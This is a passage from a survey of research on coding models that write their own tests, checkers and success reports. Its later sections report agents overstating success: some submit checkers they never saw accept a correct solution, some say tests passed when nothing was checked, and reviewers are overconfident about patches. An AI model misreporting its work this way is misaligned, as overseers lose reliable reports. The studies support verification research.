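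The gains are modest partly because the problems on which a model repairs programs well are often ones it would solve by trying again. Another reason is that repair works best when the first program is already close to correct, and ten different programs are more likely to include one that is close than two are.

Counting programs also favours repair slightly, because it ignores the text of the explanations. Counting all the generated text instead gave the same overall trends. Both strategies could use the full set of grading tests to recognise a success, so the study compares coverage. It doesn't show how well an agent without those tests could choose a program to submit.

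The researchers suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair. When a stronger model explained the faults, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 repaired more of their programs and beat fresh sampling at every budget. For GPT-4, the researchers recruited 16 people to explain failures in 40 of its programs, with two people per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every explanation.

GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations of the errors and 52.6% of the time when it used human ones. The pass rate rose from 43% to 62% on introductory problems, from 19% to 46% on interview problems and from 4% to 15% on competition problems, so the relative improvement was larger on harder problems. GPT-4 had the failing test in both conditions, so the difference came from the explanations.

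On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People were somewhat more likely than GPT-4 to suggest a large change, such as treating the problem as a different kind of graph problem, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying corrected programs.

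The study is small and did not record how long people spent on each program, but its result agrees with the experiment in which PaLM 2 repaired more answers after human annotators marked the faulty step. A failed test shows that there is an error, but the model still has to find its cause.

### When the model writes the expected outputs

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) removed the supplied tests. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests from the same description. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, for up to two rounds. The programs were graded on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have 80 and 35 times as many tests as the original benchmarks, and on 450 problems from LiveCodeBench.

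The researchers varied how much feedback the model received. In the verdict-only condition, it was told only that its program was wrong. With full details, it also received the failing input, the expected output and the actual output or error message. In an earlier version of the study, Chen, Tao and colleagues ran the same loop with oracle tests for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on HumanEval+ after two rounds.

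| Model | First program | Oracle tests, full details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

Every model improved with oracle tests and got worse with its own tests. Giving the models details instead of a verdict alone made both the gains and the losses larger for all four. A correct expected output helps a model find its mistake, but an incorrect one gives it a specific wrong output to aim for.

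On MBPP+, GPT-4o scored 76.5% both before and after two rounds of feedback with full details from its own tests. The other three models' scores fell by 1.6 to 7.4 points.

GPT-4o wrote valid inputs for HumanEval 98% of the time, and about 90% of its expected outputs were correct. But only 59% of its ten-test suites were entirely correct. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 34% (0.898^10), so the errors must cluster. Suites averaged about one wrong output, so the 41% that contained errors averaged about two and a half.

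A likely cause is that when a model misreads a description, it repeats the misreading in several tests. Three failed tests from the same suite may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence against a program than one. Writing more tests didn't fix this. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem, the share of suites that were entirely correct fell to 48%, and repairs did slightly more damage.

### How correct programs get "repaired"

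The loop treats a failed test as a fault in the program, even when the test is wrong. One HumanEval task is to find the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's function was correct, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. After the test failed, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task description to fit the test and broke the function.

Such false rejections were common. GPT-4o's tests rejected 43% of its HumanEval programs, and 77% of those rejected were correct. The loop therefore sent back 3.4 correct programs for every wrong one, so revision could increase the number of correct programs only if GPT-4o was more than 3.4 times as likely to fix a wrong program as to break a correct one.

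The same tests would have been useful for filtering programs. Of the HumanEval programs that passed, 96% were correct, compared with 88% of all programs. Passing was a good reason to submit a program, but after a failure the model needed to check the test before changing the program.

Harder problems reverse the balance between repairs and damage. The table shows this for GPT-4o, with changes in percentage points after two rounds.

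| Problems | First programs correct | Correct programs that failed own tests | Correct among failed programs | Change, verdict only | Change, full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88% | 38% | 77% | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 89% | 63% | 87% | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 33% | 85% | 30% | +6.9 | +5.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6% | 100% | 6% | +0.9 | +2.6 |

GPT-4o's tests rejected a larger share of correct programs on harder problems. Revision still helped there because GPT-4o wrote far fewer correct programs for these problems, which left fewer for revision to break. For every correct program the loop sent for revision on medium problems, it sent more than two wrong ones.

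On the hard problems, every correct program failed GPT-4o's tests, and the few programs that passed were all wrong. An agent that submitted a program only if it passed would have submitted only wrong programs, even though revision helped on average.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.4% of the hard problems at the first attempt, but all of those solutions failed the tests it wrote. After two rounds of feedback with full details, it solved only 8.6%. GPT-4o was the only one of the four models whose overall score on LiveCodeBench rose with feedback from its own tests.

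### Traces without a verdict

A test input can be useful even when the expected output is wrong. In another condition, Chen, Tao and colleagues kept the inputs that the models had written but withheld the expected outputs and the verdicts. They divided each program into short blocks that run from start to finish without branching, and recorded the variables before and after each block. The model judged from this trace whether the program needed changing.

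For the task about positions in a list, GPT-4o followed the trace, confirmed that the function matched the description and left the code unchanged. This trace recorded a real run, whereas in the 2023 study by Chen, Lin and colleagues the model wrote the trace itself, so it could contain steps that never happened.

The next table averages accuracy across HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench after two rounds.

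| Model | First program | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, full details | Trace without verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 63.6 |

Traces did better than the other kinds of feedback for every model, but two of the models still scored slightly lower than they had with their first programs. Traces seem to have helped mainly by doing less damage. On medium LiveCodeBench problems, where most of GPT-4o's programs needed repair, traces added 1.8 points and bare verdicts added 6.9.

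None of the conditions had the models reread their programs without a trace or verdict, so part of the advantage may come from letting the model decide that nothing was wrong rather than from the recorded variables. The advantage is still a reason for an agent to look at what its program did before trusting an expected output that the agent derived by reasoning alone.

### Checking properties instead of exact outputs

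Another way to avoid wrong expected outputs is to test for a property of the output that is easier to specify correctly. For example, a test can check that a sorting function returns the same items it received, in sorted order, without anyone working out the sorted list in advance.

*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) used this idea to extend CodeSIM, in which a model plans a program, writes it and debugs it by imagining how it would run. CodeSIM's developers had tried adding tests with exact expected outputs, keeping only those the model wrote in both of two attempts, but performance fell by 9.3 points. Agreement between the attempts evidently did not make the expected outputs reliable enough.

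SolidCoder first prompts the model to list inputs that might break a simple solution, and uses the list to plan the program. After writing the program, the model traces through it without running it as a first check. The model then writes property tests, and a sandbox runs them. SolidCoder saves every test that fails and runs it again after each later change, so that fixing one bug doesn't bring back another.

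On 165 programming-contest problems from CodeContests, GPT-4o solved 77.0% with SolidCoder, compared with 72.7% with CodeSIM. Two newer models also improved, GPT-OSS-120B from 87.9% to 92.1% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 95.2% to 98.2%. Gains were between 0.7 and 3.4 points on APPS and at most 0.6 points on HumanEval, where CodeSIM already scored at least 95%.

Lee and Huang also removed one part of the system at a time and tested the rest with GPT-4o on CodeContests.

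| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SolidCoder | 77.0% |
| No list of difficult inputs before planning | 53.3% |
| No mental trace before the run | 64.0% |
| Real run, but tests detect only crashes | 65.4% |
| Imagined run in place of the real one | 69.1% |
| No rerunning of tests that failed earlier | 70.3% |
| CodeSIM | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, written directly | 42.4% |

Replacing the real run with an imagined one lowered SolidCoder's score by 7.9 points, or 13 problems. This probably understates the value of execution, because the ablation changed only the later stage, which uses the model's own tests, and SolidCoder still ran the sample cases in the problem description. Keeping the run but dropping the property checks lowered the score even more, by 11.6 points. Execution was apparently not much use for these problems without a standard to compare the result with.

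Performance fell most when the model skipped thinking about difficult inputs before planning. That step improves the program as well as the tests, so its effect does not measure verification alone. Tracing the program mentally also mattered more than running it, which is surprising given the system's motto, "don't imagine—execute".

These figures don't show what each part would contribute on its own. All five reduced versions did worse than CodeSIM, the system that SolidCoder extends, so the parts may depend heavily on one another. The full system also used about 50% more text than CodeSIM on CodeContests with GPT-4o, and nearly three times as much with Grok 4.1 Fast. Lee and Huang did not compare the systems using equal amounts of text, so Olausson and colleagues' objection applies here too. More attempts with CodeSIM might have produced some of the same gain.

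Property tests can also be too weak. Lee and Huang illustrate imagined execution with the list-rotation task, where a model traces a function mentally and approves it, although it returns [2, 3, 1] instead of [3, 1, 2]. Running the function and comparing its output with the exact answer exposes the bug. But a test that checked only the length and contents of the list would pass, because both lists contain the same three numbers. A rotation test also has to check where each item ends up, whereas the properties used to test sorting determine the answer completely.

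### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

The tests in Chen, Tao and colleagues' experiments mostly erred by rejecting correct programs. Weak tests instead accept wrong ones. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In CodeContests, it reports that 46% of the programs that pass give the right outputs but are too slow for the official human-written tests. These percentages depend on which solver wrote the programs as well as on the tests.

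One example shows how a slow program can pass tests with small inputs. The input is a row of squares with different heights, and a player can step to the right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the longest possible run of steps. A simple program tries every starting square and walks as far as it can from each. This takes 190 steps on 20 squares in descending order, but about 5 billion on 100,000 squares, which exceeds the time limit.

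When a model writes test inputs directly, it tends to write short ones, which this program handles easily. HardTestGen therefore has the model write programs that generate inputs. Some produce random inputs within the allowed range, and others make sure that every category of answer appears. A third kind targets likely mistakes. To write one, the model first describes some flawed solutions and then writes a generator for inputs that would make them fail, such as a long descending row.

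HardTestGen takes the expected outputs from up to eight human-written programs for the same problem, and uses these outputs only if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model does not have to work out the answers, so any remaining weakness lies mainly in the choice of inputs.

He and colleagues measured how many accepted programs were correct, using solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and verdicts from the original contest websites. When the tests used only inputs the model had written directly, 42% of the accepted programs were correct. On the hardest problems, the figure was 8%. Adding the random and category-based generators raised it to 48% on those problems, and adding the targeted ones raised it to 56%.

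Even when the generated inputs had correct expected outputs, nearly half of the accepted solutions to the hardest problems were wrong. This is partly because a 7-billion-parameter model solves few of these problems.

An agent working on a new problem rarely has several human solutions to compare with, but it can still use generated inputs to look for crashes and timeouts. The program for the row of squares would exceed its time limit on the long descending row even if nobody knew the right answer. Finding a wrong output on a large input is harder, because the agent needs an independent way to calculate the answer or a property that the output must satisfy.

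### Newer models and methods

The models in these experiments are mostly old. Chen, Lin and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier, as did Olausson and colleagues, and the comparison between oracle and self-generated tests used models from 2024. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast are the most recent, but Lee and Huang did not test them with exact expected outputs that the models generated themselves. Current models write better programs and probably better tests, so the measured losses may not apply to them.

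However, if the tests are equally accurate, a larger share of a better solver's rejected programs will be correct. Suppose a newer model writes correct programs 98% of the time, and its tests accept 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Three quarters of the rejected programs would still be correct. The share was about the same for GPT-4o on HumanEval, even though its tests accepted only 62% of correct programs. A stronger coding agent therefore still has to consider that its test may be wrong before it changes the program.

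*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) uses a placebo control with small code models to separate the effect of a failing test from the effect of seeing the failed program again. It treats a program as a conjecture and a failing test as a counterexample, and argues that feedback is useful because of the counterexample. For the feedback to help, the test has to be correct. A mistaken test produces a false counterexample, as in the HumanEval case where GPT-4o broke a correct function.

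The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two methods that address other weaknesses of the loop. A failed test often doesn't show where the fault is, so FLARE uses a small diagnostic model to estimate which lines are most likely to contain it. CoSPlay is meant for cases where a model's tests share the errors of the program they were written with. It revises programs and tests together, using each to find mistakes in the other.

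## Agents that write their own tests and checkers

An agent that fixes a bug in a large project often has to decide for itself which behaviour to test and what the right result would be. It can run the project's existing tests to see whether the fix broke anything, but those tests didn't catch the bug, so they rarely show whether it is gone.

### More test files without more solved issues

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works through a command line, on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the model to decide how.

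The table covers the first 3,000 runs, in which six models each attempted all 500 issues. The last two columns are averages for solved issues on which the model wrote a test file. An assertion makes the test fail if a condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value.

| Model | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved | Assertions | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
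| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Too few files | Too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5. The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues, but they differ from the others in many ways besides testing. Within a single model, writing tests was only weakly related to success. Claude wrote test files for 85% of the issues it solved and 80% of those it failed to solve.

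In the other 2,000 runs, four of the models attempted the same 500 issues with a changed prompt. The researchers told the two models that wrote the fewest test files to write at least one, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the model changed its behaviour as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
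| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant, but the test files may still have helped. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for working without them runs from 32 fewer solved issues to 6 more. Kimi processed only about half as much text without the files, which could make a small loss worth accepting.

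GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues with each prompt, gaining 27 and losing 27 when the prompt changed. Much of this change is probably ordinary variation between runs. When Kimi wrote test files in both runs, 16% of its outcomes still changed, compared with 21% when it stopped writing them.

On the issues where Kimi and DeepSeek did stop writing tests, they lost 91 and gained 59, which may mean the test files helped a little. But agents may decide whether to write a test based on how hard the issue looks, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall totals.

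The experiment varied only the writing of new test files. Agents in every condition could still run the project's own tests or try a few lines of code on the command line, neither of which counted as writing a test. GPT-5.2 may have tested its patches thoroughly in these ways. The results are therefore little evidence of how agents would do if they could not run code at all.

### Why agents print more than they assert

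On solved issues, the agents' test files contained three to seven times as many print statements as assertions. Most of the print statements displayed a concrete value, such as a function's result or an object's field. Agents seem to use these files largely to find out what the code does.

To write an assertion, the agent has to commit to an expected result, and more than half of the assertions checked for one exact value. If the agent prints the output instead, it can see what the code does before committing to anything. In the experiments on small programs, models did less damage when they saw what their code had done than when they relied on expected outputs they had written themselves, so printing may be a sensible choice.

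The disadvantage is that a print statement doesn't raise an error when a value is wrong, so the model has to notice the mistake by reading the output. An agent's report that its "tests ran successfully" may mean only that nothing crashed.

The tests agents submit to open-source projects look more like conventional tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared about 180,000 test files contributed by agents with 25,000 contributed by people. The agents' files covered about twice the variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and missing values, but also contained more code that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next. The comparison looked at the text of the tests, so it can't show whether their expected results were right.

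### How well agents' tests judge patches

A common way to evaluate a test for a bug fix is to check that it fails on the original code and passes once the official fix is applied. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *SWEPatchTest* that a test can meet this standard and still be unreliable for checking other patches. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 issues, an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per issue. Twelve agents then wrote tests for each issue, and the researchers ran those tests on every patch.

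GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests were better balanced, rejecting 86% of the wrong patches and accepting 67% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted the official fix on 59% of the issues, but they classified that fix and every other patch correctly on only 9%. No other agent scored higher on this stricter measure.

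Opus 5's tests accepted correct patches at least 4.7 times as often as wrong ones. In Li's experiment, the best ratio for a judge that only read patches was 1.9. The issues and patches were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that passing a generated test is better evidence that a patch is correct than a favourable review is.

With a ratio of 4.7, passing the tests would raise the chance that a patch is correct from 35% to 72%. This assumes that the tests are as accurate on an agent's own patches as on other agents' patches, which is probably optimistic. As with the small programs, most patches that fail could still be correct if the agent is a good solver.

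In one of the issues, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed before the official fix and passed after it. But the test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error for an empty setting. The bug report specifies neither behaviour, so these differences from the official tests are not clearly the agent's mistakes. The agent's test accepted 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the wrong ones.

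Working out the expected behaviour seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents wrote a semi-formal specification of the code before writing tests for it. The tests caught the bug in 55% of runs when the specification included the rule that the bug violated, and in 19% when it did not. Bugs that are easy to describe may also be easy to test for, which would explain some of the difference. Even with that rule written down, agents missed the bug in nearly half of the runs, often because they never wrote a test for the rule.

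Agents can also revise their tests as they learn more. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote tests before the code, ran them, and then changed either the code or the tests. When all the tests passed, a prompt suggested strengthening them. The agent had to fill in 455 missing functions in existing Python projects and was graded on the projects' own tests, which it could not see.

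GPT-5-mini completed 78% of the functions this way, compared with 61% using mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 84% to 91% and a smaller Qwen model from 53% to 59%. DeepSeek often kept working after its code first passed its own tests, and it gained the most from the extra rounds. Qwen sometimes stopped while its tests were still failing.

The two agents differ in their tools and instructions as well as in how they test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing tests first. It also doesn't contradict the results of Chen, Peng and colleagues, who only asked models to write a file and gave them no procedure for improving it.

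### Checkers that have to accept every valid solution

A test for one patch can be tailored to it, but a general checker has to recognise solutions its writer never thought of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such checkers. An agent received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and wrote a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. *VerifierBench* then ran the program on solutions withheld from the agent that wrote it.

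The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 withheld solutions. Of these solutions, 1,566 are valid, including rewordings and alternative methods. The rest are invalid and include incomplete work, subtle errors and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

Agents wrote three kinds of checker. Tool-call checkers examine which functions an agent called and with what arguments. State checkers examine the resulting state of a simulated application, such as the order records in an online shop. Code checkers examine patches from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives averages for 19 models and the results for GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score.

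| | Tool calls | State | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 95 | 80 | 47 |
| Valid solutions accepted, average model | 79% | 28% | 40% |
| Invalid solutions rejected, average model | 86% | 85% | 91% |
| Valid solutions accepted, GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 31% | 78% |
| Invalid solutions rejected, GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Across all tasks, Astra's checkers rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. Every model's checkers were better overall at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, although eight models showed the opposite pattern on tool calls. On state tasks, no model's checkers accepted half of the valid solutions.

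Most false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. In a separate batch of Astra's checkers, about a third accepted no valid solution. Of the rest, between 84% and 89% accepted every valid solution. Many of the valid solutions to a task are variations on one answer, which makes it easier to accept all of them. Still, an agent should be suspicious of a checker that has never accepted a solution.

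The causes were often small. One retail task involved an order with three office items, which Astra's checker tried to recognise from a list of keywords. The list included "keyboard" and "chair" but not "headphones", so the checker counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the test system. The task allowed such edits, and all four valid patches made one, so the checker rejected them all.

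The agents had tested their checkers, but the tests did not expose these restrictions. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. In the other eight, the agent never saw a correct solution pass, said so in its final message, and submitted the checker anyway.

An agent writing a checker can find the expected result by running the task itself. When writing a checker for an exchange of earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in the simulated shop and recorded the resulting state. Its checker correctly classified all 17 withheld solutions. In another run, the agent's command line was not working, and it tried to infer the expected state by reasoning. The resulting checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

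People also write faulty checkers. The researchers dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks. In 35 of these, the benchmark's own checker counted skipped tests as passes.

The low rate of false acceptance may not carry over to an agent judging its own work. The researchers designed the invalid solutions, whereas an agent may build the same misunderstanding into both its solution and its checker.

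### When the code and the test share a misreading

Suppose an agent is building a payment service. Each payment request carries a key, so that the service can recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The specification says that keys belong to the user, but the agent assumes that they belong to a login session. It writes this function:

```
def pay(user, session, key, amount):
    if (session, key) not in seen:
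        seen.add((session, key))
        charge(user, amount)
```

The agent then writes a test for a key that appears in two sessions:

```
pay(ana, session=1, key="K7", amount=40)
pay(ana, session=2, key="K7", amount=40)
assert total_charged(ana) == 80
```

The test passes, and it runs every line of the function. Suppose Ana pays $40 and her phone loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. The app logs in again and repeats the request with the same key. The service treats the request as new and charges her another $40. The agent's test covered this situation but required the wrong total.

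The test also makes the bug harder to fix. If somebody corrects the function to remember the user and key, Ana pays $40 and the test fails. An agent that trusts the test may then change the function back.

A test written by someone who understood the specification would require a total of $40 and expose the bug. A second agent that reads the function before writing tests is likely to see `(session, key)` and assume it is intentional. A fresh agent that reads only the specification can't copy the mistake from the code, but it may still misread the same sentence in the specification.

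In one case from *VerifierBench*, an agent's own tests failed to reveal that it had misunderstood the task. The task was to run several analyses of DNA sequences with a function whose mutation type was optional and defaulted to "insertion". A checker written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing type as an empty value instead of applying the default. All the correct examples in the agent's tests stated the type, so they passed. The checker then rejected four of the nine valid solutions because they relied on the default.

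Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code affects the tests that models write. They collected incorrect programs that five models had written for short Python tasks and, for each task, kept the one that was hardest for the benchmark's tests to detect. Tests that models wrote after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

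Independent tests still missed three quarters of these faults, partly because the cases were selected to be hard. But writing a test without seeing the code doesn't guarantee that the test is good.

### A separate context or a separate model

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested two kinds of independence. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests as it worked. A verifier then wrote more tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. The verifier was either another copy of Sonnet 5.5 or a model from another provider, GPT-5.5.

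The researchers measured how many of 46 inserted faults each set of tests detected, over five runs per service. They wrote the faults for one service and had other models write the rest.

| Author of the tests | What the author saw | Faults detected | Extra text per run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, Sonnet 5.5 | Everything | 85.1% | None |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
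| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification and code together | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| Fresh GPT-5.5 | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The fresh copy of Sonnet that saw the specification and then the code detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. It detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did and none less often. In this experiment, a separate context improved fault detection, but using a model from a separate provider did not.

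Extra work may explain part of the first result. The fresh verifiers only had to test the program, and they used far more text on testing than the builder did. Those that read the code also saw slightly altered versions of the program that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. The builder never got the same budget and help, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context.

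The second result compares only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. The result also doesn't show whether another model would catch the builder's misunderstandings, because there were none in these runs. The builder's programs passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs. This may be why the result differs from that of Lu, Teehan and colleagues, who found that models filtered answers from other families better than their own.

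The builder's tests did not cover some behaviour that the code got right. In the document service, for example, the builder tied payment keys to the user, as the specification required, but never tested this. When the researchers changed the code to tie keys to the session, as in the example with Ana, the builder's tests still passed, so they would not have caught the same bug if a later edit had introduced it.

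Extra tests also produced false alarms. At most 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification left open. But if a program had to pass every test before release, a single wrong test would be enough to block it. Under that rule, the most thorough Sonnet verifier would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs.

The original count was 14 of 15, because the experiment's own software could not run some of the tests and recorded them as failures. In one run, the builder pointed out the problem and did not change its code. No builder broke a correct program after receiving a mistaken failure report, unlike GPT-4o, which broke correct functions in the experiments with small programs.

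### Choosing a patch with tests, a reader or both

An agent can also use its tests to choose among several patches. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt. With 26 attempts, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the issues. Choosing a patch with generated tests solved 43.7%, and choosing with a trained judge that read the patches solved 42.8%. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, which is 55% of the possible improvement from 34.4% to 64.4%. Either method alone achieved about 30% of that improvement.

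The combined system chooses in three steps.

1. The judge reads each patch and the record of how the agent produced it, then estimates the chance that it is correct. Only the patches with the highest estimates stay in the running.
2. The project's existing tests remove patches that break more of the old behaviour than the others do.
3. The generated tests rank the remaining patches by how many tests they pass, and the judge's estimate breaks ties.

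The two methods have different weaknesses. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug or failed even on the official fix. A few passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The judge could separate patches that had passed the same number of tests, but it was not fully independent of the agent because it relied partly on what the agent had written about its work. The patches it selected solved 37.6% of issues when it was given only the patches, and 42.8% when it was also given the record of the agent's work. In one failed attempt, the agent's comment "Great! The fix works." appeared to be among the passages that most influenced the judge.

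More than half of the improvement came from existing tests. Adding them to the judge raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and then adding the generated tests raised it to 51.0%. Extra tests were a better use of computation than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per issue raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that grading patches against a checklist selected better patches than running generated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote a checklist for a good fix, and GPT-5 then graded 16 patches per issue against it without running them. The selected patches solved 40.6% of issues for one Qwen model and 54.2% for another. When tests written by Sonnet 4.5 were used to select from the same patches, the rates were 33.6% and 49.0%. The checklist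 may have done better because it can give partial credit and describe requirements that are awkward to test.

Comparisons like this need to use the same patches for every selection method, since a better set of patches would improve any method's score. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) does this by saving eight patches per issue before trying any selection method.

A judge that is good at choosing between patches may still be unable to tell when the work is finished. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that researchers should also measure a judge's accuracy and its calibration, which is how well its estimates match actual success rates. For example, two judges may choose the same patch, but one gives it a 90% chance of being correct and the other 40%. An agent that submits only patches rated above 80% would submit it with the first judge and keep working with the second.

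## Agents' reports of their own success compared with the outcome

Most agent runs end with a message that the task is done. To find out how often such messages are true, researchers need to check the outcome independently of the agent, using hidden tests, a database or a person who reruns the work. Some studies compare the outcome with the probability of success the agent gives when asked, and others with what the agent tells the user unprompted.

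### Estimates from reviewers that can read but not run

Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate their probability of success on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. Separate agents running on the same model as the solver gave estimates before the work, after an ordinary review of the finished patch, and after a review that looked for bugs. These agents could read the repository but not run anything, so that they wouldn't see test results.

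| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate when told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

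All three models greatly overestimated how many patches would work. Their estimates for finished patches were also little better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for AUROC are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so the true values could be at chance or high enough to be of some use.

Flawed tests probably explain part of the overconfidence. If all the SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated in its audit to be broken had failed a good patch, that would account for about 30 points of the 34 to 55 point gaps between estimates and outcomes here. Wrong grades also pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5, since a reviewer gets no credit for correctly approving a patch that a bad test fails.

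Favouritism is a less likely explanation, because GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT was the better solver. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches an average of 72% and GPT's 91%.

These figures are for reviewers that were not allowed to run code. Passing a generated test seems to be better evidence than a favourable reading, so a reviewer that could run the program and try to reproduce the reported bug might do much better.

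### Why asking for bugs made the estimates more realistic

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the share of failing patches with estimates of at least 70%, from 72% to 45%. All three models started with estimates that were far too high, so almost anything that lowered them would have brought the average closer to the truth.

A reviewer that finds real faults should lower its estimates more on patches that failed than on patches that worked. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on both, so its average became more realistic through a uniform shift. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on patches that worked and 18 on patches that failed, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. The AUROC also rose for Gemini and Claude. But neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successful patches.

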